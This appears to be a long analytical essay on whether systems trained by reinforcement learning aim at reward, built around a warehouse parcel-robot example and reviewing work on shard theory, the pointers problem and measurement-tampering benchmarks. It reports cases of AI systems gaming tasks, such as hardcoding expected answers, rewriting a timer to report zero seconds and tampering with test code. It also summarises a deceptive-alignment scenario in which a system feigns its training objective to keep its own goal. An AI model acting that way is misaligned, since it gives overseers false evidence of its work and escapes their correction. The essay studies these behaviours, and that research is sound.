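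The 2022 essay was about methods that don't plan, and its author regretted not saying so at the start. The author agreed that a system optimises reward if it plans by searching ahead and scoring outcomes by the actual reward, but denied that AlphaZero aims at the reward signal, because in practice it stops searching long before most games end and relies on its network's estimates. The critics replied that errors in those estimates get corrected sooner or later.

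I think the two sides partly mean different things by "reward". AlphaZero searches only over board positions, so it can find a sacrifice that wins the game, but it can't find a way to alter the number that a computer stores after a win. Even with a perfect search, AlphaZero's goal would be to win at Go, not to get that number.

The difference matters more for a robot whose world model includes the training computer. If it chose plans by accurately predicting the stored reward, it would rate a plan to alter that number very highly, but if it used estimates that had become tied to deliveries, it would give the same plan no value. Both kinds of robot evaluate plans using something they learned from reward, so knowing that a system plans doesn't tell us which kind it is.

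### Language models that already know about reward

The 2022 essay also argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started to seek it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People similarly come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

This may be true of the parcel robot, but it isn't true of language models, which have read a great deal about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. In the numerical example, they correspond to a robot that has both concepts from the first trial. The author conceded this in a December 2025 follow-up and withdrew the argument. Prior knowledge of reward makes reward-seeking more plausible but doesn't show that it will happen, since training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the model has them while it works.

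The author gave two further reasons for finding reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Models have read that clever AI systems are always after reward, and may behave accordingly. It would also probably be easy to make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. But the author kept the essay's main claims:

- A reinforcement learner does not aim at reward by definition.
- The reward functions that engineers use in practice don't represent goals.
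- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't aim primarily at the reward signal.

Only the last of these is a prediction about what researchers will find. The author argues that it is consistent with the many cases in which language models cheat on their tasks, because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is gaming the task, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code instead of a program that works them out. The other is optimising the signal, as when a model overwrites its reward function to always return the maximum. In the warehouse, putting a photograph on the mat is like gaming the task, and editing the stored reward is like optimising the signal. The author says that researchers have seen many models game the task and almost none optimise the signal.

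The author has also said what would count as a refutation. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encourage reward-seeking, would have to produce a system that, more than 70% of the time and in varied situations, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task. The system would also have to try to influence the signal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have since tried to measure a broader kind of reward-seeking.

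A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether getting reward is its goal. If the model writes that some step will get a higher reward, it may want the reward for its own sake or for some further purpose. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in its training texts.

The line between attacking the reward itself and gaming the task isn't always clear. In one case, a model asked to speed up a program changed the timer to report zero seconds. One commenter thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself. Another replied that the model was gaming the task, because the timer only supplies an input to the reward function, as a camera does.

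Another commenter on the follow-up suggested that recent models have an aim somewhere in between, to "solve the task". On this view, a model such as OpenAI's o3 will do strange things that training never rewarded, including tampering with the code that tests its work, if they fit what it counts as a solution. But it probably wouldn't interfere with the reward mechanism even if it could, and it may have this aim only in certain kinds of coding work.

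This suggestion fits the cheating better than the simpler descriptions do. A model that fakes its way through the tests is arguably a reward optimiser under the 2022 definition, because it gets the reward without doing the work. Someone could also say that it has completed the task, if the task was to pass the tests. Passing the tests is like getting a "yes" from the camera program, which comes after the parcel in the causal chain but before the stored reward. A model could have a goal about passing the tests and no goal about either the working software its users want or the number that training uses.

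### Reward signals as evidence

Some of the critics who think capable agents aim at reward say that people do too, though inefficiently. But many people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life full of rewarding experiences.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in humans corresponds to the reward of a reinforcement learning algorithm. If it is the innate signal that food or injury sets off, then love and science are only means of getting more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If it is the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as our children's happiness, we need to explain how we learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

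De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate two jobs that reward does in the standard theory. The reward signal updates our estimates of value, but we aim at a hidden quantity called basic value, for which the signal is only evidence. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where light on the retina changes our impression of how far away a tree is, but the impression is about the tree's distance, not the retina. An artificially produced reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it comes from.

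The mathematics of temporal difference learning still works if the reward signal is only evidence of basic value. Under suitable conditions, the estimates approach the true long-term value if the signal on average equals the basic value of each step. They go wrong if the signal is systematically inaccurate, for example if healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar.

The proposal explains how a system could learn from reward without having reward as the object of its goal, but it gives less detail about what the object is. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivating us and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. For example, we could explain the behaviour of someone who organised their whole life around holiness even if nothing is holy.

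De Font-Reaulx suggests that an AI system that treats reward as evidence about its target wouldn't wirehead if it was rational, because it would be producing misleading evidence. A parcel robot built this way would treat a "yes" as evidence of a delivery and discount any "yes" it got with a photograph. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives the robot no reason to treat reward as evidence of anything else. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that also considers different hypotheses about what its rewards indicate, and it can settle on the rewards themselves because no observation rules that out. De Font-Reaulx's agent avoids this only because it assumes from the start that its target isn't the signal. Engineers would have to give the robot that assumption, along with a goal about something it never observes directly.

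## How a goal can be about something the system cannot observe

The parcel robot observes images rather than the parcel itself, and from them it can infer that a parcel is probably on the mat. The parcel's presence is then a latent variable in the robot's world model, meaning a quantity the robot infers from its observations. A robot with such a model can score its plans by how they would affect the parcel, regardless of how they would affect the images.

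Write X for the state of the world, including the parts the robot can't see, and u(X) for how well that state satisfies its goal. For each action a, the world model gives a probability to every state x that might result. The robot picks the action with the highest expected value:

E[u(X) | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

A robot with a goal about observations does the same sum, except that u depends only on the image or on the program's output.

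### Taping a photograph over the lens

Suppose the robot can either try to deliver a parcel, which succeeds 90% of the time, or tape a photograph of a parcel over the camera lens. The program outputs "yes" for every real delivery and every time for the photograph.

| | Deliver | Tape the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a "yes" | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Probability of a parcel on the mat | 0.9 | 0 |

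A robot whose goal is a "yes" tapes the photograph, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. A robot whose goal is a parcel on the mat delivers the parcel, because 0.9 is more than 0. Both robots could have the same world model, including the prediction that the photograph would fool the program. They differ only in which variable they use to score their plans.

Many mixed goals would lead to the same choice as the goal about parcels. If the robot gives weight w to the "yes" and 1 − w to the parcel, delivering scores 0.9 and taping scores w, so the robot delivers unless w is above 0.9. If a broken wheel cut its success rate to 40%, it would tape the photograph whenever w was above 0.4, which might surprise engineers who had only watched it work with good wheels.

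Wanting a parcel on the mat is also different from wanting to believe that one is there. If a robot taped the photograph over its lens and kept no memory of doing so, it would later conclude that its delivery had succeeded. A robot that chose plans by how confident it would be afterwards would therefore tape the photograph. A robot that wants a parcel on the mat also relies on an estimate, but it uses the one it makes before acting, when it can still predict that the mat behind the photograph will be empty.

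### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values can be about things people cannot observe, and that this leads to a puzzle. In one example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, and otherwise ranks it as usual. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

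People's values depend on latent variables in their own world models, and some of those variables may correspond to nothing in the world. This complicates the seemingly obvious idea that an AI should aim at what a person values and not at their estimate of it. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are, and it is hard to say what an AI should do for them if there are no ghosts.

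The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another system's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means here. Sometimes a correspondence clearly exists. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others, so an alien with very different concepts could probably recognise the pattern. In harder cases, an AI pursuing what a person values will inherit the person's mistakes if it uses their world model, but if it uses a better one, the things they value may not appear in it.

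People's behavior doesn't fully reveal their values either. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, but never find out or be able to affect it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes filling such gaps by inferring values from other values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that nearly everyone values. This method extends to events that have never happened, but it doesn't help with values about things that don't exist, such as ghosts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because they think it's harmless.

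Abram Demski replied to Wentworth that we shouldn't look for a general rule for matching one model to another, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and Demski thinks an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled.

Wentworth and Demski discuss human values that an AI is supposed to serve, but the engineers would face the same problem in studying their robot. The engineers might find the variable that the robot uses to score plans and label it "parcel" without knowing whether it corresponds to parcels, to brown boxes or to some category that no human uses.

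### When the world model changes

A goal that is clear within one world model may become unclear if the system later replaces that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states in a model.

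A goal about sensory input avoids the crisis, because the possible inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI has such a goal, since it pursues reward by definition. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we build agents to change the world, and reward is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. For each state in the new model, we estimate which state of the old model it corresponds to, and give it the value that the old state had:

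u_new(x) = Σₛ φ(s | x) · u_old(s)

Here φ(s | x) is the probability that new state x corresponds to old state s. De Blanc chooses these probabilities, and a second set for translating old states into new ones, so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible, both in what each action does and in what the agent will see.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five places. The method matched the two ends with the old ends, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the translated goal would have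 valued that place at 1 and the middle place at about 0.5, but the old goal does not determine whether those values are right.

The method is ad hoc, as de Blanc says, and takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on how things behave and look. Suppose the parcel robot learns that some of its boxes are empty. If full and empty boxes produce the same images and respond the same way when pushed, the translation will count both as parcels. The engineers would disagree for reasons involving customers, who were never part of the robot's model.

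### Objectives in the weights and objectives that refer to a model

A goal could change along with the world model if it referred to part of that model. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a system can come to pursue its training objective in every situation. In internal alignment, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches the training objective. In corrigible alignment, the system learns about the training objective as a fact about the world, and training changes the system's objective to "point to" that information.

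If the warehouse switched to green packaging, a robot whose weights specify brown boxes as its goal would ignore the green parcels until someone retrained it. A robot whose goal refers to whatever its world model classes as parcels could start delivering them as soon as it learned what they were. The second robot's goal is more adaptable, but anything that changes what its model classes as a parcel would also change what the robot pursues.

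An objective that points to a model can be shorter to specify, because the system can get the details from its surroundings. Evolution could not make humans care about spreading their genes this way, because early humans saw nothing from which they could have inferred that DNA exists. It would have had to build in the whole concept. Goals about food and pain needed much less built in, because food and pain are closely related to what the senses detect. However, a system that has to look up its objective has less time to pursue it.

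A system can know its training objective without having it as a goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system's training objective is to reach corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will give it the goal of reaching A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can then reach B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They expect that a system is likely to become deceptive if it can model its training objective, cares about what happens after its weights change, and expects training to end. They describe this analysis as speculative.

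The engineers need the goal to refer to the part of the model about parcels, not the part about the training objective. The training objective counts only the program's outputs, so a parcel robot whose goal referred faithfully to it would tape the photograph over the lens.

### Whether training can aim at something in particular

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, thinks nobody knows how to deliberately give a system a goal about something it cannot observe. In item 19 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, on MIRI's website, he claims that there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goal point to particular things in its environment, rather than to "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". He adds that we know of no function of a webcam's images that guarantees safety for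 everyone outside the picture. Whatever images we ask for, some possible worlds would produce them and still be disastrous for us.

Yudkowsky concedes that a trained system's goal might accidentally point to something in the environment. He also concedes that humans have ended up with goals at least partly about their environments, along with many about their own internal states.

The webcam argument shows that the training computer can't distinguish a parcel from a perfect imitation if all its data are the same for both, but not that the robot's goal will be about the data. Whether it will be depends, as it did for the two-weight unit, on which features are easy for the network to use. If its world model already has a variable for parcels, that variable may be easier to use than the output of a program that was never part of its input. So the argument supports Yudkowsky's claim about our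 lack of control better than a prediction that goals will be shallow.

Alex Turner distinguishes between three things that we might try to produce:

- a mind that values its own sensory input
- a mind that reliably values something in the world beyond its senses, though we may not know what
- a mind that values a particular kind of thing, such as diamonds

Turner agrees that researchers have had no method for the second or third. But a child who grows up with a dog usually comes to care about that dog for its own sake, and this happens in millions of homes. So some process must start with an untrained mind and end with a goal about a particular animal.

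The genome can't specify such a goal directly. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* compares this problem to ours when we try to find the concept "tree" inside a trained network. The genome can't connect a fear circuit to the concept of death, because that concept forms during life and in an unpredictable place. Turner infers that fairly crude innate rewards, combined with learning, must be enough to attach values to concepts the genome can't access.

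Turner and Quintin Pope call their account of this process shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at them. The smile sets off the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives language a larger role. On this view, human values are mostly verbal concepts that people learn without reward, and that become linked to behaviour through simple rewards and through imitating what others approve of.

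One reader replied to Turner that everyone, including Yudkowsky, already accepted that minds can care about the world. The open question is how much the human example helps us choose what an AI cares about. Some human examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Our interest in sex, for instance, is tied to direct sensory reward, and with contraception it leads less reliably to children. The reader thought the common wish not to live in a simulation was better evidence, because no sensory reward seems to shape it directly.

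The human example refutes the idea that learning from reward can only produce goals about reward or sensation. But evolution adjusted human brains to their innate rewards over a long time, and we don't know how much of the result depends on that adjustment.

### A story about diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) tells a story about how engineers might deliberately produce an AI that values diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the difficulties of defining human values, and expects many of the story's details to be wrong.

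First, the AI learns to predict large amounts of data, including plenty about diamonds, and so acquires a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating humans, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them. The engineers start rewarding it for approaching diamonds only after this. They also swap the diamond for other objects and penalise the AI for approaching those, so that it doesn't simply learn to pursue shiny things. Since the AI already has a concept that fits the rewards, Turner expects training to connect that concept to its movements, producing something like "if there is a diamond nearby, go towards it".

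The tasks then become harder, such as getting through a maze or winning a game of chess, but there is always a diamond at the end. Something like Byrnes's "Finders Keepers" effect should keep other concepts from replacing the diamond concept. Eventually the AI understands its own training and protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds.

The AI in the story steers towards typical diamonds, so the story doesn't require an exact definition of a diamond, and hard questions about purity can be left for later. But Turner lists a change of world model among the open problems. An AI that has thought of itself as a robot might discover that it is running on computers in several places, and it is unclear what "being near a diamond" would then mean to it.

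Wentworth objects that the people giving the rewards will make systematic mistakes. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its gripper between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. If some simple pattern in the errors earns extra reward, training will strengthen influences that exploit the pattern more than it strengthens the intended influence. Wentworth also points out that the AI gets rewards for being near diamonds and never for making them, so it might have no interest in creating diamonds and might even dislike their being far away.

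Pope replied that networks find it very hard to infer the distant process behind their rewards, and that people don't usually end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuits. Turner added that the AI would already have the concept of a diamond when the rewards began, but would never have encountered the labelling process. Wentworth answered that the AI wouldn't need to understand the whole process, because picking up on a simple regularity in the mistakes would be enough.

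Whether the robot's goal is about parcels depends largely on how much training weakens a concept that sometimes fails to match the reward. The parcel robot's earlier record had 10,000 successful deliveries and 50 errors by the program. Wentworth suggested that a concept's influence might grow exponentially with the number of rewards it predicts. If each failure halved the influence of "parcel" relative to "whatever the program accepts", 50 failures would divide it by about 10¹⁵, and the goal about parcels would effectively disappear. Turner thought the loss might be roughly proportional to the share of errors, which here is only 0.5%. Wentworth later said that the exponential rule isn't obvious and that the objection doesn't depend on it, because the exploiting influence could come to dominate in several other ways.

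*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* raises the related objection that the AI would end up with goals about glitter, stones cut in certain styles, or closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asks why the AI wouldn't have these goals in addition to one about diamonds. Turner agrees that the right goal may fail to form and considers this one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but thinks simple changes to the training would probably help.

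I find Turner's account of how a concept gets connected to a goal plausible, especially when the network has the concept before any rewards arrive. Wentworth's objection seems strongest for long training runs, which give a network many chances to find the errors. But the story is a thought experiment, and argument can't establish how quickly a real network finds them.

### Separating a measurement from the event it measures

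The parcel robot can have a goal about parcels only if its network represents the difference between a parcel and a "yes". In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers could get a language model to make this kind of distinction without telling it which cases are which. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once so that an outcome seems to have happened when it hasn't.

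Their simplest test uses short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" carry out several actions. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone.

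The researchers gave the model 5,000 trusted examples, built from simple actions that never falsify the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The diamond was missing in one in five of the untrusted examples in which all three measurements were positive. The model learned to predict the measurements. The researchers then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself, without information about where the diamond really was in the untrusted examples. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

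One method trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something has interfered with them. It then uses the classifier to look for the same signs in cases where all the measurements are positive. In the warehouse, engineers could add scales under the mat and train the classifier on cases where a photograph fooled the camera but not the scales. This might help it to recognise a photograph with a brick on top, which would fool both.

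Another method removes the direction in the activations that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a classifier on the trusted examples, in the hope that what remains of the activations will reflect the diamond.

Roger and colleagues tried these and other methods on four sets of data:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
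| Stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors | Looking for signs of tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten according to complicated rules | Looking for signs of tampering helped somewhat |
| Computer programs that pass their tests but may be wrong | No method helped much, and the simple ones did better |

As an upper limit, they used a classifier trained on the correct answers. For the diamond test, they write in one place that none of the four methods came close to this limit and in another that all four did. For the stories, some of the simple methods did worse than guessing, because what distinguished good outcomes in the trusted stories was associated with bad outcomes in the untrusted ones.

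The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026, and the model that judged programs could barely predict the test results. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves and did not train any model to tamper. The methods did best on the diamond test, which the researchers considered the least realistic. Since then, coding models have tampered in real cases, such as the model that changed a timer to report zero seconds.

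These experiments show that, at least in simple settings, a network trained only to predict measurements can contain usable information about the event behind them, but not that a network will use this information as its goal. Even if the engineers used a tampering detector to withhold rewards for photographs, the detector's output would be one more event in the causal chain after the parcel, and the robot's goal could be about that output instead.

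## Learned objectives with no particular external object

Parcels, camera images, the program's "yes" and the stored reward are particular things that the robot's movements could bring about. A trained system may also have learned something that isn't directed at any of them, such as a habit or a readiness to do whatever it is told. People can feel anxious about nothing in particular, although Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has an object. If a learned objective can also be about nothing in particular, or about the system itself, we may be wrong to look for an external thing that it is about.

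### Habits and the devaluation test

Habits are the plainest candidates for behaviour without an object. An animal may acquire one because of its results and later carry on regardless of them. Psychologists identify habits with a test called outcome devaluation, which Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes in rats:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
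2. In separate sessions, the experimenters give it pellets together with an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. Control rats get the pellets and the injections on different days.
3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses without delivering any pellets.

If the rat presses less than the control rats do, it was pressing for the pellets, but if it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit, even though the rat would refuse a pellet if offered one. The experimenters withhold pellets in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn during that step that pressing brings something unpleasant.

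Long training often produces habits, but not always. When a lever is always available, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form one. In one experiment, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and only half of the tones brought a pellet. After about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats were still pressing for the pellets rather than out of habit. When every tone brought a pellet, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

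To run the test on the parcel robot, the engineers have to change what a delivery is worth without letting the robot practise deliveries. They could place it beside a mat with a parcel already on it, give it a reward of −1, and then freeze its weights and start it on the far side of the bay. Suppose that later rewards count for 0.9 as much per step, as before, and that staying put is worth 0. What happens next depends on what the robot has stored:

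| What the robot has stored | Value of setting off, before | Value of setting off, after | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of setting off | 0.9 | 0.9 | Delivers |
| Where each movement leads, and what a delivery is worth | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | Stays put |
| How much discounted delivery to expect from setting off, and what a delivery is worth | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | Stays put |

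The last robot uses a successor representation. It passes the test without working through the route step by step, and *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that animals in the older experiments may have done the same. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an outcome guides the action, but not that the system plans. In a real network, the penalty might also lower the stored value of setting off, because the same weights serve both situations. To control for this, the engineers would need a second copy of the robot, penalised for something unrelated.

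Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not yet run a version for language-model agents. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, then either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tell the agent that the outcome is worthless. They would also silence the pathway from cue to response, if they could find it. If silencing it made the agent sensitive to the outcome's value, its knowledge had been intact and the habit had been overriding it.

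The test can also make a goal look like a habit. In some experiments, people ate one food until they were full and then kept pressing the key that earned it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 people in which one outcome changed from winning money to losing it. This time most participants responded to the change, and those who didn't had often misunderstood it. Setting a network's reward to zero is likewise not enough to test whether it has a goal, because the network may never have been pursuing that reward.

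Knowledge of outcomes can also exist without guiding action. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models that navigated small grids and shopped on a simulated website. They trained a simple classifier to read from each model's activations which available action was best. In the grids, the classifier was right while the model chose a worse move at 34% to 58% of decision points, and the reverse happened at fewer than 2%. The models often shuttled back and forth between the same squares. These results resemble a habit overriding knowledge, but the researchers didn't test for habit by devaluing an outcome, and a classifier can extract information that the model never uses to compare actions. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier used had only small, inconsistent effects on the models' choices.

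Whether a habit is about anything depends on what we mean by "habit". Many researchers equate habits with stored action values, like that of the first robot in the table. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that such values still represent expected future reward, and its own framework uses a habit strength that does not. A stored value is about reward in that it predicts reward, but neither kind of habit contains a state that directs the system towards deliveries. I therefore think habits have no object in the sense that goals do. Butlin's account counts systems trained by Monte Carlo control as agents. Because these systems store only average returns, they can, slightly surprisingly, be agents in Butlin's sense and still fail the devaluation test.

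### Rules about conduct and desires about process

An assistant can follow a rule against lying without trying to bring anything about. Suppose one lie now would prevent five lies by other assistants. An assistant whose goal is to reduce the total amount of lying would tell the lie, while an assistant following the rule would refuse. The rule does have an object, since it is clear what would count as breaking it, but that object is the assistant's own conduct. Unlike making a delivery, following the rule is never finished.

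Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a way of treating goals that suits such rules. A goal expresses a preference among policies, which in the simplest case divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and others proved in 2021 that for some of these divisions no reward function will do if it looks only at the latest step. A small example shows why. Suppose the parcel robot passes two pallets on every trip, and the rule is to keep to the same side of both. Write r₁(L) for the reward for passing the first pallet on the left, and so on. Each consistent trip would have to earn more than each mixed trip. But

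[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] = [r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

so the two consistent trips together earn exactly what the two mixed trips earn together. The difficulty disappears if the robot remembers which side it chose first and the reward can depend on that memory. The rule is about a pattern in the robot's behaviour, and no single step contains the pattern.

Some desires are about an activity rather than its result. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of musicians who enjoy the patterns in the piece they are playing. It defines a goal as a preference over how likely different sequences of actions and observations are, so a goal can be about how something unfolds.

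In an earlier paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, used this idea to infer what rats were after in a task where they poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water. They gave each sequence of trials a score:

g = β₁(big − small drinks) + β₂(short − long delays) + β₃(right − left pokes)

If a rat's choices depended only on side, the feature weighted by β₃, its goal would be about its own movements. The researchers found the weights that best fitted the rats' behaviour. The weights on drink size and delay were clearly larger than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. This suggests that the rats cared about what they got rather than which way they turned, although the method could only find goals built from the three features in the formula.

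### Curiosity and goals that agents choose

When rewards are rare, engineers often add a reward for curiosity, commonly the squared error between what the system predicted and what it then observed. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) say that systems trained with such rewards don't represent goals. They reserve "goal" for a compact representation of what to achieve together with a function that measures progress towards it.

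That seems right about the reward, but a network trained with it could still come to seek out whatever it can't predict. The object of its goal would then be partly internal, because the goal would concern the relation between the network's predictions and what it sees. Suppose a door in the warehouse always opens when the robot approaches. The robot's prediction starts at 0, meaning "stays shut", and moves halfway towards 1 on each visit. A nearby light comes on at random half the time, so the robot can do no better than predict 0.5.

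| Visit | Squared error at the door | Squared error at the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

From the third visit onwards, the light is more attractive than the door, although neither has changed. The robot could stay at the light forever without learning anything. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes research that avoids this trap by rewarding improvement. The error at the door falls by 0.75 after the first visit, whereas the light offers no improvement. The table also suggests a way to check whether a robot rewarded for error has a goal about its own errors or a goal about doors, since only a robot with a goal about its errors would linger at the light.

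Gershman's own proposal is that agents make their own objective functions. An ordinary objective, such as a reward for deliveries, is the same for every agent. A subjective function depends on features of the agent, and Gershman's example is the temporal difference error that the agent expects to experience. If the agent's estimates V̂ stay fixed while it adds up these errors, each estimate except the first cancels out:

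δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) − V̂(s₀)

The expected total is V − V̂, the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the value of delivering a parcel at 0.9, but estimates the value of stacking pallets at 0.2 when it is actually 0.6. It chooses stacking, because the difference is 0.4 for stacking and 0 for delivery. Once it has learned what stacking is worth, that difference also falls to 0, and the robot stops favoring it. A variant gives some weight to ordinary value, so that familiar goals still count for something.

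People sometimes choose goals for reasons other than their payoff. In an experiment that Gershman cites, most children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it preferred pencils they had to jump for. As Gershman says, though, the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm. The goals it would produce also still have external objects, such as stacked pallets, and only the standard for choosing among them is internal.

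### Goals supplied by the prompt

Engineers can also deliberately leave the goal open by making it one of the network's inputs, an approach called goal-conditioned learning. *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) explains that DQN estimates Q(s, a), the value of an action in a state, while a goal-conditioned network estimates Q(s, a, g), where g is the current goal. With one value of g the robot takes a parcel to the mat, and with another it takes the parcel to the roof. The weights are the same in both cases, so examining them alone would not reveal a destination. They specify a role that different destinations can fill, much as "the person at the front of the queue" picks out different people at different times.

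A language model trained to do whatever its prompt asks is similar, but there are two ways to describe what it has learned. It might have no goal until a prompt supplies one, or it might have a standing goal that its prompts get fulfilled. These two kinds of model could behave differently if they were able to edit their prompts. A model with the standing goal might replace a difficult request with an easy one, while a model that had adopted the difficult task as its goal would have no reason to.

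Either way, the prompt's wording doesn't fully determine what fills the role. If a camera program had checked every delivery during training, "put a parcel on the roof" might lead the robot to seek a "yes" from the camera on the roof. The rest of the context matters too. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated how far language-model agents drift from the goal in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. When a switch of goals was the only pressure on them, agents that had drifted almost always described a hybrid of the original goal and the competing one. They drifted further when the instrumental phase of the task lasted longer. When models have to choose their own goals, something in them still favours some goals over others. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that their choices usually don't match people's.

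### Many influences and no single goal

CHAI's summary of shard theory describes context-dependent influences that suggest another way a system could lack an overall object. A child who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, an influence toward plans that the child expects to lead to juice. Other shards influence the child toward other plans. Each shard may be about something definite, such as juice or a friend, without the child having any single goal that all of them serve.

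Suppose the robot usually sees two jobs at a time and chooses one, and different pairs activate different shards. It prefers delivering to sweeping, sweeping to charging, and charging to delivering. If one score u explained all its choices, then u(deliver) > u(sweep) > u(charge) > u(deliver), which is impossible. We could restore consistency by treating "delivering with the charger in view" as a separate outcome, but if every situation gets its own score, the scores don't help us predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

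The evidence that real systems work like this is mixed. Brown and Young's agents showed little sign of it, since one ranking of objects predicted most of each agent's choices. But researchers have found goals that depend on context in a network that navigates mazes. Some readers of shard theory doubt that such an arrangement would last in a capable system, because the shards might settle into a compromise that amounted to a single goal, or one group might come to control the system's behavior. Others object that the theory has no mathematical definition of a shard, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

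### Goals that determine what a system distinguishes

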